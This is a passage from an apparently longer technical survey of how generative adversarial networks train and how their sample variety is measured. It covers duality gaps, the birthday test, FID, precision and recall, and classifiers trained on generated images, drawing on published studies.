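Trained GANs can produce good samples without being at an equilibrium. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and WGANs with a gradient penalty on Gaussian mixtures, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then examined the second derivatives of the losses at the points where training settled. The two networks together were stable, but the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so it could have lowered that loss by moving in certain directions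 if the discriminator had stayed fixed. The generators still performed very well.

Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball rolls off a still saddle, but if the saddle turns fast enough, the downhill side becomes the uphill side before the ball gets far. In a GAN, the discriminator turns the saddle by adjusting to each change in the generator. This would explain why images deteriorated when Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, since freezing it stops the rotation.

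Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a different target, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator respond before anyone scores the generator's move. They replace V with

V_prox(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²,

where the last term keeps the response D′ close to the current discriminator. With a very large λ the discriminator can't respond at all, which gives the ordinary equilibrium. With λ = 0 it responds fully, which gives the minimax solution. In the one-weight game, the best response is ψ + θ/λ, so V_prox = θψ + θ²/(2λ). The extra term is a bowl in θ, which damps the generator's movements much as the gradient penalty damps the critic's.

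When they repeated the freezing experiment with V_prox and λ = 0.1, the images kept most of their quality. The trained networks were therefore close to a proximal equilibrium, though not to an ordinary one. Training on V_prox also raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, for example from 4.16 to 4.56 for a WGAN with clipping. But it used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

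In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2018) challenge another assumption, that each step must bring p_g closer to p_data in some divergence. They found that GANs can learn distributions in cases where they should fail under this assumption. The one-weight game with a penalty shows how, because θ converges to zero even though the JSD doesn't fall as θ shrinks, as with the parallel lines.

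### Measuring progress with the duality gap

Because the two losses can rise and fall without showing whether the generator is improving, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, propose tracking the duality gap:

DG(G, D) = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V(G′, D)

This adds up what each network could gain by switching to its best response. It is never negative and is zero only at an equilibrium.

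With networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least 2 JSD(p_data, p_g). The first term is −log 4 + 2 JSD, by the 2014 proof. The second is at most −log 4, because no discriminator can score higher than that against a generator that matches the data. (Grnarova and colleagues halve V, so their bound is the JSD itself.) For the coin generator with 80% heads and a discriminator that always outputs ½, V is at its ideal value, but the gap of 0.101 reveals the error. If the same generator faces its best discriminator, the gap is 0.614, because the generator could lower V a lot by switching to all tails. The gap therefore depends on both the generator and the discriminator. To judge the generator alone, one can use the first term.

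For real networks, Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap by training a copy of each network's current opponent for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data to train the GAN, train these opponents and compute the gap. If the opponents aren't trained well enough, the estimate will be too low.

On mixtures of 8, 20 and 25 Gaussians, the gap went to zero when training succeeded and stayed large or swung widely when the generator jumped between modes. On MNIST, the gap stayed flat, well above zero, for a generator that had settled on a single digit. A flat gap can therefore mean that training has stalled without succeeding.

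If the game has no equilibrium, the duality gap can't reach zero, even for the best available generator. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) therefore bases its measure on proximal equilibria, which exist in more games.

### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine several of these ideas in a model called R3GAN. They start from a relativistic loss, which earlier researchers had introduced. The discriminator gives each image a score d, and its loss compares a real image x with a generated one:

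E[log(1 + e^(−(d(x) − d(G(z)))))]

The discriminator lowers the relativistic loss by scoring real images above generated ones, and the generator is trained to raise it. With the ordinary loss, a single boundary may separate all real images from all generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving its samples just across that boundary, even if they all end up in one place. The relativistic loss compares each sample with individual real images, which in effect keeps a boundary near each one. Earlier work had proved that, under certain assumptions, this loss has no local minima that correspond to dropped modes, and that a path that never goes uphill leads to the solution.

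Gradient descent may still not follow that path. In the one-weight game, the relativistic loss differs from the original only by a constant, so the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss alone doesn't always converge, and that adding R₁ or R₂ makes it converge locally under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues.

They tested this on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three digits, giving 1,000 equally common modes. A classifier trained on MNIST identified the modes in the generated images. With both penalties, the relativistic loss recovered all 1,000 modes, while the ordinary GAN loss recovered only 693. The KL divergence of the generated mode frequencies from the true ones was 0.08 for the relativistic loss and 0.93 for the ordinary one. If the ordinary GAN had produced its 693 modes equally often, the divergence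 would have been 0.37, so it also got the proportions wrong among the modes it produced.

With R₁ alone, training diverged early under both losses, and changing γ between 0.1 and 100 didn't help with the relativistic loss. The local theorem covers R₁ alone, but its guarantee applies only near the solution and didn't prevent this failure at the start of training. Huang and colleagues found that the discriminator's slope exploded on generated images, where R₁ doesn't penalise it. Early in training, these images are still far from the real ones. No theorem yet shows that training with both penalties reaches the solution from an ordinary starting point.

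The stable loss also made it possible to remove many of the tricks in StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator, and replace its networks with more modern ones. On photographs of faces, the final model reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the improvement came from the networks. In shorter training runs, the new loss lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and the new architecture then lowered it to 7.05.

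## What do trained GANs leave out?

In theory, a generator can fool its discriminator while producing only a small part of the data. To find out how much variety trained GANs lose, researchers have counted repeated samples, looked for missing objects and computed scores that compare thousands of generated images with real ones.

### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about one half, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Arora and Zhang, in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied the same calculation to generators. If a generator produces N images, all equally often, the chance that a batch of M samples contains a repeat is about

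1 − exp(−M²/(2N)).

This is one half when N is about 0.72M², so the batch size at which repeats become common gives an estimate of N. Generated images almost never match in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates:

1. Draw a batch of M samples.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs. For faces, the distance between pixel values works well enough.
3. Look at these pairs and judge whether any of them show the same image.
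4. Repeat with new batches to see how often duplicates turn up.

Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. The formula then gives at most about 115,000 different faces. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate M², which gives 160,000, but both numbers are smaller than the training set. With 640 faces, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, which implies about 89,000 different faces, roughly in line with the first estimate. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a GAN that also trains a network to recover the noise from an image, needed a batch of about 1,000 faces to produce a duplicate half the time, which suggests a support of up to a million by the M² estimate.

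A million is five times the size of the training set, but probably still far below the number of distinct real faces. Arora and Zhang argue this informally, by pointing out that most of us know several thousand people and the only lookalikes among them are twins.

Arora and Zhang looked up the training images closest to the duplicates and found different pictures. The generators had therefore produced new images rather than copies, but too few distinct ones.

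The theory of limited discriminators predicts that a GAN with a larger discriminator will produce more varied samples. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs whose discriminators differed in size by a factor of up to 64 and kept everything else fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces the GANs could generate grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test.

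Variety can also differ greatly between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels, 50 samples were enough to find duplicate cars or frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships took 500. By the formula, the GAN can produce about 1,800 different frogs and 180,000 different ships. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images of each.

The test is unreliable when some images are much more common than others. Suppose a generator produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 then contains a duplicate 61% of the time, so the test suggests a support of a few hundred images, although the true number is unlimited. A generator that draws half its samples from only 29,000 faces and never repeats the other half would also give the DCGAN's result. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure. They found an example in a DCGAN trained on bedrooms, where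 43 of 900 samples had the same corrupted noise pattern.

### Missing objects

The birthday test estimates how many images a generator can produce but doesn't identify what is missing. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compares the average area that each kind of object covers in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. It measures these areas with a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object.

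Bau and colleagues found that a GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Among GANs trained on bedrooms, a WGAN with gradient penalty produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got these about right but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. The researchers also combined the differences between generated and training images into one score, which was 428 for the WGAN, 85 for Progressive GAN (an intermediate model) and 23 for StyleGAN, so GANs were already improving quickly by 2019.

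A generator might draw people so badly that the segmentation network fails to recognise them. To rule this out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest image the generator could make. Searching over the noise input didn't work for such deep networks, so they searched over the values that pass between an early layer and the later ones. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they can't draw an object, neither can the whole generator.

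The closest images the search found looked like ordinary scenes with the object left out. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence were missing completely. These omissions probably come from the generator rather than from the search missing a better match, because the search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly.

### Inception Score

The Inception Score uses Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each generated image x, the network gives a probability p(y | x) for each class y. Averaging these over all generated images gives p(y), and the score is

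exp(E_g[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))]).

The Inception Score is high when a classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across images, but it doesn't compare those images with real ones. A generator that produced only one perfect picture per class would therefore get the maximum score of 1,000.

Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) saw something close to this while developing StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN for ImageNet. An early configuration made very similar images within each class. Its Inception Score was 57.6, but its recall, a measure of coverage explained below, was only 0.004. A change to how the network represented classes raised recall to 0.15 and lowered the Inception Score to 35.8.

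### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID does use real images. It takes 2,048 features that Inception computes for each image, then compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ between real (r) and generated (g) images:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Any two distributions with the same means and covariances therefore have an FID of zero, including the earlier mixture of two bell curves and the single broad curve fitted to it.

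Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, computed FID for real ImageNet photographs, as if a perfect generator had produced them. Compared with the full training set of 1.2 million photographs, a random sample of 10,000 scored 4.13 and a random sample of 50,000 scored 0.85. So FID depends on the number of samples, and less than 1% of the data is enough to get a score that would count as good for a trained model.

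The choice of features matters too. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgements from over 1,000 people on whether an image was real or generated. The images came from 41 generators, including GANs and diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many steps. On three of the four data sets, people mistook images from diffusion models for real ones most often, yet GANs often had the better FID. Stein and colleagues found that the diffusion models' realism did not come at the expense of variety, and that features from another network, DINOv2, gave rankings much closer to people's.

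A single score such as FID also doesn't separate realism from variety. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID tracked realism more closely on face datasets and coverage more closely on varied datasets such as ImageNet.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall score realism and coverage separately. In feature space, each real image is the centre of a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images.

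A stray generated sample can inflate recall because the ball around it is far too large. Suppose the real data are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generator produces 0 and 1. With k = 1, the balls around its samples cover everything from −1 to 2, so recall is 0.6. If the generator also produces a meaningless 100, the ball around that sample extends down to 1 and covers the missing 3 and 10, which raises recall to 1.

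Vashist and colleagues altered sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs to see how the scores would respond:

| Set of photographs | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| All classes, but 100 of them make up 90% | 26.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.76 | 0 |

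Even real photographs reach a recall of only 0.71, and removing nine tenths of the classes only halves it. When 900 classes are made rare but not removed, recall rises slightly, although a classifier trained on such data would be trained on few examples of them. FID detects both changes but hardly responds to the copies. The zero in the last row is an artefact, because each photograph's nearest neighbours are its own copies, so the ball around it has zero radius.

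The third row illustrates a general limit. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) points out that both scores can be 1 for entirely different distributions with the same support. The scores also depend heavily on k. Vashist and colleagues measured one recent generator's recall as 0.44 with k = 1 and 0.80 with k = 5.

Several researchers have proposed improved measures. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on simple artificial distributions, and every measure failed many checks. The standard recall measure detected modes disappearing one at a time but failed when nine of ten modes shrank together. None of the six coverage measures behaved correctly when a generator replaced two separate modes with one broad one. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish whether a generator is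 good in absolute terms, though they may still help to compare generators.

### Have later GANs closed the gap?

By the standard recall measure, GANs have caught up with guided diffusion models. Sauer and colleagues reported ImageNet recall of 0.28 for BigGAN, the leading GAN of 2019, and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL. A diffusion model, ADM, reached 0.63, but only 0.53 with guidance, which steers samples towards the requested class and makes them more realistic but less varied. Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced GigaGAN in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*. In their ImageNet tests, recall was 0.38 for BigGAN, 0.61 for both StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN, and 0.62 for ADM with guidance.

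These tests used Inception features, which may make StyleGAN-XL look better than it is, because it was trained using networks that, like Inception, had learned to classify ImageNet images. Kang and colleagues noted that StyleGAN-XL had the best FID of the models they compared by eye, but its images looked worse than those of GigaGAN and ADM.

Vashist and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with DINOv2 features, k = 1 and 100,000 samples per model. They also measured the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one, where lower is better:

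| Model | FID | Recall | Distance to nearest generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN (GAN) | 6.67 | 0.06 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.09 | 0.18 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion, 250 steps) | 1.92 | 0.35 | 53.9 |
| JiT-H/16 (diffusion, 99 steps) | 1.65 | 0.40 | 52.7 |

StyleGAN-XL covers the data much better than BigGAN but clearly worse than the diffusion models, even though its FID is close to DiT's. The gap has therefore narrowed without closing. (R3GAN is not in this comparison.)

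The distances probably overstate the difference in variety, because they also grow when images are less realistic. Vashist and colleagues made one slightly distorted copy of each photograph in a set, so no photograph was left out. As they increased the distortion, the average distance from an original to its nearest copy rose from 31.4 to 35.0.

### Adversarial losses in fast diffusion models

Diffusion models are slow because they need many steps per image. Distillation trains a "student" network to do the same job as the original "teacher" in a few steps or one. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial distillation, in which a discriminator compares the student's samples with real ones after noise is added to both. This is similar to Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy for thin supports.

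Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, tested whether such students keep the teacher's variety. They drew k images for each text prompt and recorded the best result according to an automatic checker. Suppose a student gets one prompt right 90% of the time and another never, while its teacher gets each right 40% of the time. With one image per prompt, the average success rate is 45% for the student and 40% for the teacher. With the best of ten, it is 50% for the student and 99% for the teacher.

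Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. With one image per prompt, every student beat its teacher. With up to 256 images per prompt, the teachers overtook four of the five students on every benchmark. The exception was LCM-SDXL, whose loss trains it to follow its teacher's path from noise to image in fewer steps.

These students differed in much more than their losses, so Wang and colleagues also trained students from one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, with the same architecture and data. At the end of training, the student with an adversarial loss was ahead of the teacher at up to 16 images per prompt but behind at 32 and 64. Its images for a given prompt were also much more similar to each other than the teacher's were. A student trained with MeanFlow, which imitates the teacher's path and has no discriminator, stayed ahead throughout. The checker only tests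 whether images match the prompt, so this experiment measures coverage of correct answers rather than of p_data.

An adversarial loss can also improve coverage when the alternative loss covers even less of the data. *One-Forcing* (2026) reports adding one to a one-step video generator's distillation loss, which was based on reverse KL and so tolerated dropped modes. Recall rose from 0.457 to 0.711, but the variation between videos for the same prompt stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with FLUX.1-dev, because recall was measured on only 256 videos and a few stray samples can raise it.

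## How accurate are classifiers trained only on generated images?

Recall and similar measures estimate how much of the data a generator covers, but some omissions reduce a classifier's accuracy much more than others. A more direct test is to train a classifier only on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones.

### Five GANs on faces and rooms

Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, ran this test on five GANs: DCGAN, WGAN, ALI, BEGAN and Improved GAN. They used celebrity faces from CelebA and rooms from LSUN, a large set of photographs of scenes, all at 64 × 64 pixels. These GANs don't let the user choose a class, so the researchers trained one GAN per class. To tell smiling faces from others, for example, they did the following:

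1. Train one copy of the GAN on the smiling faces and another on the rest.
2. Draw equally many images from each copy, as many in total as the real training set contains, and label each image by the copy that produced it.
3. Train a classifier on these images and an identical one on the real training set.
4. Compare the two classifiers on real test images.

They also checked the labels with a separate classifier, which they call an annotator, trained on real images. For comparison, they trained classifiers on small random subsets of the real data.

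| Training images | Annotator agrees with label | Linear classifier | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 156,160 real faces | 92.4% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| 1 in 256 (610 real faces) | | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| 1 in 1,024 (about 150 real faces) | | 76.2% | 71.2% |
| DCGAN | 96.1% | 77.1% | 63.3% |
| WGAN | 98.2% | 83.4% | 65.3% |
| ALI | 93.3% | 80.1% | 55.8% |
| BEGAN | 93.5% | 69.5% | 64.1% |
| Improved GAN | 98.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% |

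The last two columns give accuracy on real test faces. A ResNet, a standard deep network for images, was more accurate when trained on about 150 real faces than on 156,160 faces from any of the GANs. The linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, lost less accuracy when trained on generated faces. But even with samples from WGAN, the best GAN for this task, it did no better than with a real training set between 64 and 256 times smaller. Drawing ten times as many samples raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for ALI and by at most 0.1 for the other four GANs.

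A ResNet classifying bedrooms and kitchens reached 99.1% accuracy when trained on real images and between 51% and 56% when trained on generated ones, compared with 50% for guessing. BEGAN didn't converge on these data. The annotator agreed with only 84% to 94% of the generated images' labels, so poor images may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

The design may exaggerate how badly the ResNets did. A separate GAN generated each class, and each GAN may leave its own faint artefacts. The ResNets reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and a deep network could do that by learning to recognise each GAN's artefacts, which wouldn't help it classify real photographs. The linear classifier is less able to learn such artefacts, so its results are probably the better guide to how much variety the GANs lost.

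### Boundary distortion

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to what they call boundary distortion, in which a generator produces too little variety at the edges of a class. They first showed it in a GAN trained on a 75-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. The generated samples had very unequal variances, so in some directions they rarely reached the outer parts of the distribution.

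They then illustrated the effect on a classifier using two classes, each a two-dimensional Gaussian. Reducing the variance of only one class along one axis by a factor of 100 moved the boundary that a linear classifier learned away from the correct one.

A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the real "low" and "high" classes are bell curves centred at 0 and 4, both with standard deviation 1. The best cut-off, 2, classifies 97.7% of real inputs correctly. Now suppose the generator reproduces the high class exactly but gives the low class a standard deviation of only 0.1. The best cut-off for the generated data is about 0.42. It classifies at least 99.98% of generated samples correctly but only 83% of real inputs, because a third of the real low class lies above it.

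This example also shows why high agreement with an annotator is weak evidence. An annotator that uses the correct cut-off of 2 agrees with 98.9% of the generated labels, compared with 97.7% of the real ones. The faces in the table show the same pattern. Images are easier to label when the generator produces only typical members of a class.

Santurkar and colleagues describe boundary distortion as a form of covariate shift, but their Gaussian example doesn't fit the definition, which requires the relationship between input and label to stay the same. In the one-dimensional version, a real input of 1 belongs to the low class with 98% probability, while a generated sample at 1 almost certainly has the label "high". This change hardly shows up in the annotator's results because few generated samples fall in that region.

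The researchers used the same annotators to measure mode collapse. They trained each GAN without labels on equal numbers of images from several classes, then counted how many of its samples fell in each class. GANs trained on three kinds of room produced fairly even shares of each, but with five kinds, some almost disappeared. The most common class often changed during training, and longer training didn't restore the balance. Training a separate GAN for each class prevents imbalance between the labelled classes, but unlabelled kinds of image within a class, such as faces in profile, can still be underrepresented.

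### GAN-train and GAN-test

One GAN per class is impractical for data with hundreds of classes. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, therefore used conditional GANs, and they defined two scores:

- **GAN-train** is the accuracy on real images of a classifier trained on generated ones.
- **GAN-test** is the accuracy on generated images of a classifier trained on real ones, where the correct answer is the class that the user requested.

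GAN-train falls if the samples are unrealistic, mislabelled or too similar to each other. GAN-test falls for the first two reasons but not the third, so a generator that returns one good image per class can get a perfect score. To confirm the difference, the researchers altered real CIFAR-10 images and scored them as if a GAN had made them. When they cut a slightly noisy training set to 5,000 images, GAN-train fell from 91% to 80% and GAN-test stayed at 95%. When they increased the share of pixels randomly replaced with black or white ones from 1% to 20% of each image, GAN-test fell from 82% to 15% and GAN-train barely changed.

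The comparison was between SNGAN, which limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling each of its layers, and a WGAN that uses a gradient penalty. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes with 500 training images each. The ImageNet images were 128 × 128 pixels.

| Data | Trained on real images | SNGAN: GAN-train | SNGAN: GAN-test | WGAN: GAN-train | WGAN: GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
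| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% | | |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 45.0% | 59.4% | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | 59.1% | 9.3% | 39.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Santurkar and colleagues note that even a small set of real digits is enough to train a good classifier, so the near-perfect result on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks. On ImageNet, the classifier trained on the WGAN's samples was 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on real images was much more accurate on SNGAN's samples than a classifier trained on those samples was on real images, which suggests that the samples lacked variety.

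GAN-train showed differences that other measures did not. On CIFAR-100, SNGAN and the WGAN both had an FID of 15.6, and five people who compared their images in pairs had no significant preference. However, GAN-train was 45.0% for SNGAN and 26.7% for the WGAN.

Shmelkov and colleagues also varied the number of generated images used for training. On CIFAR-10, GAN-train accuracy stopped rising at 15,000 to 20,000 images for SNGAN and at about 5,000 for DCGAN. The birthday test suggests that a GAN can produce far more distinct images than this, tens or hundreds of thousands, so most further samples were distinct but did not improve the classifier's accuracy.

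"How good is my GAN?" interprets a GAN-test score well above the accuracy on real images as a sign that the generator has memorised its training data. But the generator in the one-dimensional example scores high without memorising, because its samples for the low class cover too narrow a range.

### The classification accuracy score on ImageNet

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals ran the GAN-train test on larger models and named the result the classification accuracy score (CAS). They replaced each ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images and tested it on the 50,000 real validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the right class, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its first five choices.

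They compared BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, with VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN. VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into grids of codes and learns how probable each code is, given the codes before it. BigGAN-deep can use truncation, which redraws noise values that are farther from zero than a chosen threshold. A lower threshold makes the images more realistic but less varied. All images in the table are 256 × 256 pixels.

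| Training images | Top-1 | Top-5 | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.09% | 91.47% | 332 | 2.47 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 77.59% | 43 | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 40.98% | 64.37% | 50 | 28.67 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65% | 65.92% | 109 | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07% | 62.97% | 215 | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 15.66% | 32.88% | 316 | 14.37 |
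| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.11% | 13.24% | 339 | 20.75 |
| Real images after VQ-VAE-2 compression | 69.90% | 89.46% | 204 | 8.69 |

At its best setting, BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its classifier was 12 percentage points less accurate. Compared with real data, top-1 accuracy fell by 41.6% of its value and top-5 accuracy by 27.9%. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures in the wrong order.)

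The Inception Score was even more misleading than FID. At a truncation of 0.2, BigGAN-deep scored higher than real photographs, but a classifier trained on its samples was wrong 95% of the time. The last row, included as a check on FID, is for real photographs that VQ-VAE-2 compressed and restored, which look nearly identical to the originals. A classifier trained on them is almost as accurate as one trained on the originals, yet their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0, whose samples give a classifier only 39% accuracy.

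On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on images from two GANs reached 71.87% and 76.35% accuracy. Both did better than the classifier trained on images from PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel (64.02%), and one also did better than the classifier trained on images from PixelCNN's successor, PixelIQN (74.26%). Training on real images gave 92.58%.

Average accuracy can also hide classes on which a classifier fails completely. On ImageNet, the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's samples misclassified every real validation image in four classes: balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas. On six others, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on real images. The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's samples got some images right in every class, and it was more accurate than the BigGAN-deep one in 87.6% of classes.

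### Why a high score doesn't prove that p_g equals p_data

A perfect generator's samples would train a classifier as good as one trained on real images, so a gap as large as BigGAN-deep's proves that p_g differs from p_data. Ravuri and Vinyals give three reasons why the two could differ even without a gap.

The first is memorising the training images. A generator that does this has the same CAS as the real data, because the classifier is trained on the same images.

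The second is that a classifier needs only the probability of each label given the image. Suppose half of a generator's samples come from p_data and the other half are noise that looks like no real image. The generator's distribution then has a total variation distance of 0.5 from the data, but its label probabilities are still correct for any real image. With enough samples, a classifier can learn those probabilities and be as accurate as one trained on real data, because it can treat the noise as a separate region that contains no test images.

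The third reason is that accuracy depends only on which label the classifier ranks first. If the correct label has a probability of 1 and the classifier gives it 0.51, the answer still counts as right. Such a classifier could have a perfect CAS and still be a poor choice for a hospital that needs to know how certain each diagnosis is. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a score based on the probabilities, such as the Brier score, removes this problem, though it made little practical difference in their experiments.

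### Getting more out of GANs

Wu, Donahue and colleagues (2019), in *LOGAN*, raised CAS by changing how BigGAN-deep trains. Before each update, they moved part of the noise input a step in the direction that raised the discriminator's output, then trained both networks on the resulting image. They argue that this reduces the cycling that gradient training can cause. At 128 × 128 pixels, top-1 CAS rose from 40.64% to 47.86%, while a classifier trained on real images of that size reached 68.82%. They stopped training the classifier when its accuracy peaked. If they measured that peak on the test images, the score is slightly too high.

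One can also leave the generator alone and use it better. Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, took a BigGAN that others had trained and chose ten ImageNet classes, including red foxes and the difficult balloons. With 13,000 randomly drawn images, a ResNet-18 reached 70.6% on real test images, against 88.4% with real training images. They tried three improvements:

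- **Fresh samples.** Replacing half of the images after each pass through the data raised accuracy to 78.6%. Over 150 passes, the classifier saw almost a million different images.
- **Hard samples.** Adjusting the noise input to lower the current classifier's confidence produces images that are harder to classify. On a fixed set of 13,000 images, this raised accuracy to 73.6%.
- **Recalibration.** Many networks rescale their internal values using averages from the training data. Recomputing these averages on real images, without their labels, raised accuracy to 76.4%.

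All three together gave 85.6% accuracy. Training for ten times as long, with fresh samples and recalibration, gave 88.8%, about the same as the 88.4% from training on real images. The test set had only 500 images, so the difference is two images. The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier trained on real images had a fixed set of them and a tenth of the training time. Recalibration itself uses real images, and without it the best result was 81.8%.

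The benefit of fresh samples seems to conflict with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that ten times as many samples barely helped. BigGAN is a much stronger generator than theirs, so its additional samples probably added more variety. Santurkar and colleagues also tested the larger sets only with a linear classifier, which can't make much use of additional data.

### Diffusion models

CDM, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, reached a top-1 CAS of 63.02%. That is 20 percentage points above BigGAN-deep, which was trained on the same images, so a lack of training data can't explain the gap.

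Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, took Imagen, a text-to-image model already trained on a large outside collection of images and captions, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on ImageNet. Its CAS was 64.96% with images of 256 × 256 pixels and 69.24% with images of 1,024 × 1,024, the latter less than 4 points below the score for real data. The classifier received both kinds at the same reduced size, so the larger images apparently retained more useful detail.

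This result may overstate what one can learn from ImageNet alone, since some of the variety may come from the outside images. Azizi and colleagues also used accuracy on ImageNet's validation images to help choose how strongly to guide the samples, and then reported accuracy on the same images. The gap was wider for eleven other networks, which were 6.2 to 8.4 percentage points more accurate when trained on real images than on generated ones.

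For this one model, sampling settings with a lower (better) FID usually produced images that trained a more accurate classifier. FID may therefore be a reasonable guide for tuning a single diffusion model, even though it failed as a comparison between BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2.

Azizi and colleagues also added generated images to the real training set. Doubling the set raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.12%, but adding nine generated images for every real one lowered it to 73.70%.

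### Newer text-to-image models

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained on images from newer text-to-image models were generally less accurate on real photographs, even though the newer models' pictures look better. The study tested thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025, all trained on outside data and none fine-tuned on ImageNet. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 was trained on the results.

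The decline was clearest when the prompt contained only the name of the class. Newer models follow prompts more closely, but with such a short prompt they tend to produce the same kind of attractive picture. Detailed captions improved the results, but a language model wrote them by describing real training images, which someone who needs generated data may not have.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained classifiers on depth maps, which keep the shapes in an image but remove its colours and textures. The accuracy gap between classifiers trained on real and generated data was smaller with depth maps, so unrealistic textures lower accuracy as well as lost variety.

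*Fast and Useful* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) tested text-to-image models, both distilled students and their teachers, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 1,281 generated images per class. The teachers ran without guidance, because guidance lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on the images. This fits *CADMA* (2026), where guidance raised a measure of how tightly samples cluster from 0.042 to 0.145.

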